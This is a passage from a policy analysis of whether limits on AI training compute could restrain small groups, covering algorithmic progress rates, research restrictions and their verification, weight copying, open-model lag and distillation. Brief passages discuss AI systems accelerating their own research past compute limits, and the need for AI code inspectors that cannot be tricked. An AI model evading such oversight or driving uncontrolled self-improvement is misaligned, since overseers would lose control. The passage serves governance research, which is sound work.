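More compute cannot reduce a model's loss (its prediction error) below 1.7, but a tenfold increase removes about 30 per cent of the loss above that level. Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. They assume that hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and methods by 2.8. The "meek" developer never spends more than $1,000, so its effective compute (its compute adjusted for better methods) grows about fourfold a year. The frontier developer also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows fourteenfold.

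With these numbers, the gap in loss grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. It shrinks even though the frontier developer is spending over 300,000 times as much by year ten. The frontier developer could not keep this up for twenty years, because it would have to spend more than $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output, on a single model. But if its spending stopped growing sooner, the gap would be even smaller.

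It is uncertain when the gap would peak. For a developer with GPT-2's 2019 budget, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak in the early to middle 2020s. Under an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the gap would widen for about ten years before it began to close.

The biggest weakness of this argument as an objection to a training limit is that the meek developer improves only because hardware and methods do. Gundlach and colleagues treat that progress as given. If much of it comes from the large projects, a limit would slow it, and cheap models would improve more slowly too. At the rates Rahman assumes under a treaty, the meek developer's effective compute would grow by about 60 per cent a year instead of quadrupling. In a follow-up paper from the same group, Fogelson and colleagues accept that large developers' secrecy could also slow cheap models substantially, though they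 expect these models to catch up in the very long run as long as shared progress doesn't stop entirely.

Lower loss is also not the same as greater usefulness. Gundlach and colleagues say their result may not hold for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, because such models can go beyond imitating human text. It may also fail in competitive situations, where a small advantage can decide who wins.

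Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any score with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right, the gap between cheap and frontier models eventually disappears. On a score with no maximum, the gap generally persists unless the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Both cases occur in chess. The best programs may keep getting stronger indefinitely, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a stronger program.

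They illustrate this with tasks that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has timed by how long a human takes. In their calculation, a developer with a fixed budget starts level with the frontier when GPT-4 appears in March 2023. It then follows the same path at about 55 per cent of the speed. Putting their constants into the formulas gives these results:

| Measure | Date | Fixed budget | Frontier |
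|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a four-hour task | Late 2026 | 25% | 65% |
| Success on a four-hour task | Early 2033 | 92% | 99.9% |
| Length of task it completes half the time | Late 2026 | 1.1 hours | 8 hours |
| Length of task it completes half the time | Early 2033 | 67 hours | 14,000 hours |

Fogelson and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration, not a forecast. The fixed-budget developer nearly catches up on the four-hour task, but the gap in the length of task it can manage keeps growing. Which measure matters depends on the danger. If a model can do serious harm once it reliably completes one fixed job, such as automating a phishing campaign, then cheap models will eventually be able to do that harm. If an attacker has to outwit a defender who has a better model, the attacker's disadvantage may last.

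For dangers of the first kind, Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restricting compute can only delay the spread of a capability. The waiting-time formula implies the same, because the wait for any capability is finite as long as methods or hardware keep improving. The meek models thesis is therefore a reason to expect a limit's effect on small groups to wear off, but it doesn't show that a limit would fail to hold them back. The value of the limit then depends on how long the effect lasts and what people do in the meantime.

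### The gap between large and small models in 2026

Small models still trail frontier models by a wide margin on some kinds of work. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared the two on tasks that an AI agent does by typing commands into a computer, such as repairing software and configuring servers. The best frontier systems succeeded 87.4 per cent of the time on one set of these tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 28.8 per cent for the strongest small models.

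"Small" here means fewer than ten billion parameters, not a small training budget, though the compute needed to train a model of that size is close to what a small budget can buy. By the rule of six, the $1 million group could train a nine-billion-parameter model on about 13 trillion tokens. But one of the small models in the study, Qwen3.5-9B, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the other, Tmax-9B, is a further-trained version of it. Alibaba has data, staff and larger models that a small group lacks, so a model that such a group trained from scratch would probably do worse than these two.

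Small models did much better when they could try many times. With 32 attempts at each task, Tmax-9B solved 61.8 per cent of the tasks at least once, about the same share as GLM-5.2, a frontier open-weight model, solved with one attempt. The small models were worse at identifying which attempts had worked. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and asked it to choose the best. Tmax-9B's choice was correct on 37 per cent of tasks and GLM-5.2's on 44 per cent, while a perfect judge would have reached 56 per cent. So a group that can easily check whether something works can close part of the gap by running a weaker model many more times.

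These results don't settle whether cheap models are converging on the best ones, because they come from a single date and the meek models thesis predicts that the gap will be wide before it narrows. The evidence over time is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had rapidly closed in on the best models. But when they grouped open-weight models by number of parameters, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

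The data on prices may be better evidence for inheritance than against it, because a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to make. A large developer can distil an expensive model into a small one, and Gundlach and colleagues allow for this when they calculate what a fixed sum will run. If nobody trained the expensive models, developers would have nothing to distil the next generation of cheap ones from.

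The same problem affects one of the most striking findings of Mertens and colleagues. Among the major developers, the least compute used for any model that scored 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell fiftyfold in about two years. The later model in that comparison was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result to imitate the original. The comparison leaves out the compute used for the original, so a group with no larger model to start from could not have matched the result with the same compute. A score of 15 per cent is also low, since the best model in the study scored about 85 per cent.

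The results from 2026 and the few years before therefore fit the inheritance argument fairly well. Large projects still have a big lead on difficult work, while older capabilities get cheaper quickly, partly because developers can build small models from large ones. Nobody has yet observed how fast cheap models would improve if the large projects stopped.

### New capabilities and old ones

The inheritance argument supports the claim that a limit could keep small groups from getting capabilities that nobody has yet, but not that it would take away capabilities they already have. A criminal group that already commits fraud with an open-weight model could continue after a training limit came into force, and might even get better at it with practice. Reducing that harm would take other measures, such as better fraud detection.

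Some capabilities exist only in models that a few companies have trained but not released, and a training limit would not remove these either. The companies could still publish the weights or sell access, and Pilz and colleagues warn that rival companies, governments or major terrorist groups might steal the weights. Keeping such models away from small groups depends on security and release rules, which a limit on new training does not provide.

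The line between new and old capabilities is also less clear than it sounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved suddenly because users began telling them to work step by step. People may find other abilities like this in models already on their hard drives, and a limit on training would not prevent that.

The compute needed for a new capability, C in the waiting-time formula, is also usually unknown until someone has trained a model with that capability. Researchers disagree about how predictable jumps in capability are, so a government could not be sure that a particular limit was low enough to prevent a new one.

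Gundlach and colleagues call the years when large developers are well ahead a "governance window", when rules can be aimed at a few organisations. They doubt that restricting compute will be enough after that. In a summary of their work, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) suggests that governments may also have to regulate data, algorithms and new research. MIRI's draft already includes restrictions on research, but most other proposals for training limits do not.

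The timing of a limit therefore matters a lot. Small groups can keep a dangerous model for good if developers release its weights the month before the limit takes effect. If the limit comes before anyone trains that model, small groups might have to wait years for it, and longer if progress in methods also slowed.

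## How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

A training limit caps the number of operations a developer may use, but better algorithms let the developer train a more capable model with the same number. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, after one year a run at the limit will produce a model that would previously have needed three times as much compute. How quickly this weakens the limit depends on how fast algorithms improve, and on whether they would keep improving if nobody could train at the largest scale.

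### Effective compute

Researchers put compute and methods on one scale by asking how much compute a model would have needed with older methods. They call this its effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Suppose a new way of filtering training data lets a developer reach a given test score with half the compute. The efficiency gain is two, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the filter has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A training limit restricts compute, but the efficiency gain can still grow. That growth is usually called algorithmic progress, although it includes better data as well as better algorithms.

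Researchers have to infer the rate of progress from models that developers have released. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes two ways to do it. One is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. These lines often rest on a handful of models, and a few imply absurdly fast progress, such as 30,000-fold a year. The other is to fit an equation that relates capability to compute and release date. This uses more data, but it relies on assumptions that may be false, for example that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Both methods depend on uncertain estimates of training compute.

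### From 3 to 60 times a year

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress is about threefold a year. It comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 that counted only pre-training. In 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Later estimates are mostly higher. Most tests of AI become too easy within a year or two, which makes long trends hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then fitted a simple equation:

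capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of the day, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

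e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. The factor is about 4 with the Llama 2 family alone and about 20 with Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50. Their central estimate rose to 9 when they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figure. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. In an average that gives more weight to the levels the author trusted most, it falls about 60-fold a year.

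These researchers measured different things. The threefold estimate ends in 2023 and leaves out post-training, so it misses the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024. The 60-fold estimate includes post-training and reasoning models. It also measures catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls, whereas the sixfold estimate tracks the models that set new records. Distilled models such as Minitron 4B look more efficient than they are, so Ho and colleagues excluded them.

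The last column of the table shows what each rate would mean for MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took 500 times that much compute. The calculation assumes that developers start with methods as good as Grok 4's and that the rate stays constant.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a run at the limit matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 5.7 years |
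| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, without distilled ones | 6-fold | 3.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best methods | 9-fold | 2.8 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2.7 years |
| MIRI, median | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 2.2 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | Same | 60-fold | 1.5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess has an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, and MIRI's own forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200. These ranges are too wide to plan around a single number. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a model like Grok 4 would fall below the limit within six years, while MIRI's draft is meant to last for decades if necessary.

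If efficiency rose tenfold a year, as the high estimates suggest, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that differences in the models' design could explain so large a gain, and thinks better data explains a large part of it. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues for this from experience but admits to having no detailed evidence. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment to separate the two effects. They compared GPT-2's recipe with that of OLMo 2, an open model, and a 2019 collection of web pages with a much larger and more carefully filtered one from 2025. Most of the gain came from the data, though they warn against concluding that the work on models hardly mattered.

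Better training data can weaken a limit, because anyone can download a well-filtered dataset once someone has published it. But developers also use strong models to write and select training data, so a limit that stopped those models from improving would slow progress in training data and leave small groups with less to copy.

### Gains that depend on scale

All the rates in the table rest on the assumption that an improvement helps everyone equally, whether they train with 10¹⁶ FLOP or 10²⁶. Ho and colleagues say they assumed this because they lacked data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by rebuilding old methods and comparing them with new ones. Several of these researchers also worked on the "meek models" papers.

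The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same prediction error. The parts included ways of representing word order, ways of keeping the network's internal numbers in a stable range, and rules for adjusting the weights. Removing most of these parts increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including a switch to a new basic design, made a small model 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the benefits evidently overlap.

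Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other papers for three changes they had not tested. These were a factor of 2 for networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Together with the gains already counted, these multiplied to a factor of about 76. Epoch AI's 2024 study had implied a factor of 22,000 over the same period, 2012 to 2023, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

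To look for it, they trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. But when they removed the main improvements made to transformers since 2017, the modified model lagged by about the same factor at every size.

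They found one other change whose value depends on scale. In 2020 an influential paper advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. A 2022 paper showed that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Developers who followed the earlier advice wasted little compute in small runs but a lot in large ones.

Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of

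352 (transformer) × 3.7 (balance of size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The unrounded figure is 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of it. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the whole gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as progress of 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier.

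The frontier figure rests on a bold extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the trend has to hold over another five orders of magnitude. The study also includes no experiments on data and doesn't cover reasoning models. Epoch AI adds that models improved a good deal in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, consider it settled that past progress favoured large runs.

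Earlier work supports the same conclusion. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that help at any size together made the model 3.5 times more efficient, while published estimates of the efficiency gain from the transformer at large scale range from 10 to 50 times or more.

The argument about small groups depends heavily on what counts as small. A run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP costs about $25,000 at October 2026 prices, and a group with $3 million can afford a run more than a hundred times larger. Such a group already gets the benefits that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale, as does anyone who trains just below MIRI's proposed limit. The finding that small developers gained much less holds for people working with a few chips, but it is weak evidence about a well-funded small group in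 2026. It does suggest that future improvements may also favour runs larger than such a group can afford.

### How a limit would change research

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulatory limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Developers forbidden to train large models would lose the extra benefit that known methods have at that scale, and might also fail to discover new methods. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique from 2019. Researchers first tried it on small models, which had memory to spare, and its value became clear only as models grew.

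Tom Davidson, another researcher, objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100s. MIRI's draft would require approval for many experiments of that size, but Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would not affect them.

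A limit could also change what researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which A is the quality of methods and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better methods help here only while A is smaller than T. Once A is larger, capability stays at T² however much methods improve, so a training limit would eventually stop progress. But Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for why past methods have favoured large runs: developers expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it. If compute stayed scarce for a long time, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

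A shift in research towards small runs would be the worst outcome for anyone hoping to hold back small groups, because the new methods would suit exactly the runs those groups can afford. DeepSeek-V3 shows how a shortage of chips can lead to more efficient training. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on a restricted version of the H100, compared with about 31 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. Yet Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale, so this is not a clear case of research turning towards small runs. Methods for very small runs improved only 1.5-fold a year while most of the money went into large ones, and nobody knows how much faster they would improve if that money went into small runs instead.

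### When experiments are the bottleneck

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and treat experiments as the only thing that limits research. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and methods improve according to

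yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of methods, and E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. When training compute grows at the same rate as E, halving that rate therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

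Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to check the model's prediction that, within each family, the time horizon rises with training compute along a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for both. The fit was good, though the trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Under those forecasts, AI models that complete month-long tasks half the time are projected to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and those that succeed 80 per cent of the time seven years later than the past trend suggests.

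In OpenAI's forecast, compute keeps growing, only more slowly. Under the same equation, progress would slow much more sharply if experimental compute stopped growing altogether. Suppose that β and λ are both 1 and that methods improve 3.5-fold a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate, until a government freezes all experimental compute at its current level. Methods would then improve by the same absolute amount each year. After ten years they would be about 14 times better, instead of about 275,000 times. Other values of β would change the 14-fold figure a lot, but the percentage improvement would still shrink each year.

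A training limit would not stop experiments, however, which take up most of a leading company's research computing. The limit applies to each run separately, so a company could run thousands of experiments below it. A rule like California's SB 27, which would cap the share of computing that goes to frontier research, is closer to the kind of limit that would slow progress under this model.

### If AI does the research

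The model's weak point is its assumption that people and AI systems cannot make up for a lack of experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress speeds up without more compute. If such a singularity is possible, a limit on training could fail even if everyone obeyed it.

Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would happen. Better methods make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better methods. With compute held fixed, progress keeps accelerating if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

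1 × r × 6.5 > 1

The 1 is the ratio of the rate at which methods have improved to the growth rate of research effort. The 6.5 is how strongly capability, measured by Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, responds to effective compute. The unknown, r, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and it has to exceed about 0.15.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic staff reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. If 16 points bring a fourfold gain, each point raises productivity by about 9 per cent, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but that each point now adds more than it used to. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

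The evidence is mixed on whether AI can speed up AI research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. In tests that Anthropic published in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. But when METR let AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents soon ran out of improvements to find, and spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run achieved little.

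A training limit would not stop anyone from running a model that can already do AI research. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) therefore counts models that can automate AI research as dangerous in themselves. Once they exist, governments would have to monitor what people run as well as what they train, and find even small clusters. Barnett and his colleagues at MIRI want a halt before then. AI already does a good deal of the research at the leading companies, so there may not be much time left.

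### Lowering the limit

If algorithms keep improving, governments could lower the limit in response. To hold effective compute constant, they would have to divide the limit each year by that year's gain in algorithmic efficiency. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10²² FLOP after three years if efficiency tripled each year, and to 10²¹ FLOP if it grew tenfold each year.

A run of 10²¹ FLOP costs about $1,900. The sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep without inspection could finish it in under two days, so the rule on clusters would no longer help enforce the limit. Governments would have to lower the cluster threshold too, and smaller clusters are harder to find. Barnett writes that if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling compute would probably be infeasible.

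Governments would also have to know the rate of algorithmic progress. If they assumed threefold progress a year when the true figure was tenfold, the limit would be 37 times too high after three years. They would learn of the mistake from the capabilities of new models, after developers had already trained them. MIRI's draft starts with a margin of safety, but at the higher rates in the table even a generous margin would be gone in a year or two.

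### Restricting research

The alternative is to slow the research itself. Barnett thinks governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research. The draft agreement includes such restrictions, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help check whether countries are complying. Scher, who also worked on the draft agreement, leaves open exactly which research would be illegal.

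Experiments with new algorithms are hard to detect because many need few chips. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had taken fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP, to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them properly takes larger clusters, which are easier to detect.

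People are easier to watch than small clusters. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could advance the frontier. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could pay people who report secret projects. The American financial regulator already pays people who report fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. As a precedent for searches, Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspections at short notice anywhere in a member country, with no right of refusal. No country has ever requested such an inspection.

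Companies that already work on AI would have to accept closer supervision. They might register research plans in advance, host permanent inspectors, and let an AI system read their code and report only possible violations. Using an AI to read the code would protect trade secrets better than human inspection, provided that nobody could trick or tamper with the AI. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the permitted methods don't explain.

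One of Scher's more promising ideas is to have inspectors examine the code for every large training run on a declared cluster. A secret project might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but it could not use the method on a large cluster without showing it to the inspectors. This would do much more to stop a company or a state than a small group, because the group would not need a declared cluster if the discovery made small runs more powerful.

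Scher guesses that a ban with credible penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. Scher calls this speculative, but most companies would obey the law and investors would leave. Rahman makes the much less optimistic assumption that progress would continue at 1.5-fold a year under the agreement.

Ideas are also harder to control than chips because nobody can take them back. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, but the spread of untracked chips as only "difficult". Scher concedes that the secrets behind better algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge. One employee can carry such a secret to another company or country, and only a few people need to understand it for a project to use it. A restriction that works for ten years and then fails once may lose much of what it gained.

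This is a strong objection to relying on research restrictions forever, but a weaker one to using them for delay. For that, restrictions would only need to reduce how often new methods appear and how widely they spread, even if existing methods remain known. Small groups mostly use methods that others have published, packaged and tested. Someone who found a better method illegally would have good reason to keep it secret, so it might take years to reach a criminal group with no researchers of its own.

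AI systems would weaken this defence as well. A ban deters people partly because they fear prison and a colleague might report them, but neither applies to a copied model running on hidden chips. Scher suggests preventing the development of models that can do AI research, for instance by limiting code to 5 per cent of their training data, and keeping any that do exist from spreading. Otherwise a secret project would need only chips and a copy of the weights, and would no longer have to recruit rare experts.

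## Copied, stolen and distilled models

A training limit would do almost nothing about models that already exist. Some developers publish their models' weights, and the best of these models are only months behind the frontier.

### Why nobody can take a model back

The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so one portable drive can hold them. A one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many homes have, could transfer them in a little over two hours. Copying doesn't change the original, so a company may never find out that someone has copied its weights.

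Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a terabyte of weights, and rent for about $44 an hour at the October 2026 price. Sixteen is the largest number that MIRI's draft agreement would leave uninspected in one cluster. Some newer models are too big for a cluster of that size. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. The draft would therefore make the very largest open models harder to run in secret, but smaller ones would still fit on an uninspected cluster.

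If a government ordered a developer to delete a finished model because it was too dangerous to keep, the developer might obey and still have no way to prove it. Large training runs use many copies of the weights on different chips and save the unfinished model at intervals, so many copies would exist before the order was given. Tamper-proof logs would help, but Barnett warns that someone might still extract the weights from the hardware by indirect means, which would be easier for the developer than for any outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

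This matters most between rival governments, since each would have to trust that the other had kept no copy. Without that trust, they would have to monitor what people run as well as what they train, even on small clusters. Barnett rates both the creation and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. If a company had shared the weights with only a few partners, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but could hardly confirm that they had succeeded.

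### How far open models trail the frontier

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by counting the days since a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with a general capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

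Lags measured at release make open models look closer than they usually are. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day.

Epoch AI avoided this problem by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is generous to open models, since an open model counts as level if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of resamplings of the data. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

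Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) derives a figure of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, advocates open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

The true gap is probably wider. Developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily for public tests, whose questions anyone can see. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so these comparisons can't include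 them.

| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model, general index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | Best American open model, same index | 3 December 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open model each day, general index | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
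| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4, CAISI's combined measure | April 2026 | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests; private tests | Undated | 4–6 months; 8–10 months |

Even ten months is short compared with the 4.6 years that a group with $1 million would have to wait before it could train its own model like Grok 4. The small group gets almost all of its advantage from someone else's decision to publish.

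Developers who publish their models don't need enormous training runs either. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scores 148 on the institute's capability index. Grok 4, from half a year earlier, scored 147 with an estimated 86 times as much compute. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative and both scores have wide margins of error, but other leading open models of the time, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, used even less compute than Kimi K2.5.

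All of these runs exceeded the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft, but they were well under the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and hundreds of times smaller than Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷. A high cap would therefore leave companies like Moonshot free to train and publish models of this size. It would slow them only if they depend on what larger developers produce, and some may depend on it heavily, through distillation.

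### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can distil a rival's model without its weights. It needs only the answers that the rival's service gives to customers, which it uses to train its own model, the "student". Many companies forbid customers to train competing models on the answers they receive.

DeepSeek provided a test of how much ability distillation transfers. In January 2025 it used solutions written by its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models, including a 32-billion-parameter model built by Alibaba. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Alibaba's original model scored 47 per cent and the distilled version 62, according to scores collected by Epoch AI. DeepSeek reported about 71 per cent for R1, so distillation closed roughly three-fifths of the gap. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge, distillation raised the score only from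 70 to 74 per cent, while R1 scored 84. One plausible reason is that worked solutions teach a model how to reason better than they teach it facts.

Distillation can take very few examples. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained the same Alibaba model on 1,000 worked answers from one of Google's Gemini models, and it scored almost 60 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. The training probably helped the model make better use of what it had learned in its original training, since a thousand answers could hardly have taught it much science.

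That original training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of six (6 × 32 billion parameters × 18 trillion tokens), more than twice what a small group could buy with $3 million. Distillation is cheap for a group that can start from a strong open model, but a group that had to train its own student from scratch would still face most of the cost.

Companies have been accusing one another of unauthorised distillation since January 2025, when OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, as The Decoder reported in its coverage of Kimi K3.

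These accusations come from competitors and from a government that wants to stay ahead of China. Even if they are all true, they don't show how much the copied answers contributed. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 lags so far behind American models at writing attack code. Closed developers block many requests for such code, so a model trained on their models' answers can't learn much about writing it. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into that skill.

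A provider can sometimes detect distillation from the pattern of requests and close the accounts, though a customer with a legitimate reason to ask thousands of hard questions produces a similar pattern. Under a training limit, developers could still distill existing models but would have no better ones to distill. A high cap would slow open developers within a year or so if they owe much of their progress to distillation, but would hold them back much less if they owe it mainly to their own methods. Kimi K2.5's score is consistent with either explanation.

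### Frontier performance on one graphics card

Small models trail the frontier by more than the best open models do, but they run on gaming hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a model running on one top gaming graphics card could match the best models of six to twelve months earlier. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings up to the end of October 2026, contains no newer estimate.

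The estimate starts with memory:

memory needed = weights + working memory + overhead

The RTX 5090 has about 30 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI allowed 6.6 for the working memory a model uses for a text of about 8,000 tokens, and 2 for overhead. The remaining 21 gigabytes hold about 40 billion parameters compressed to roughly half a byte each. Epoch AI then drew one trend line through the best models that fit on such a card and another through the frontier models, and measured the average time between them. The lag was about six months on Artificial Analysis's general index, seven on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and twelve on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

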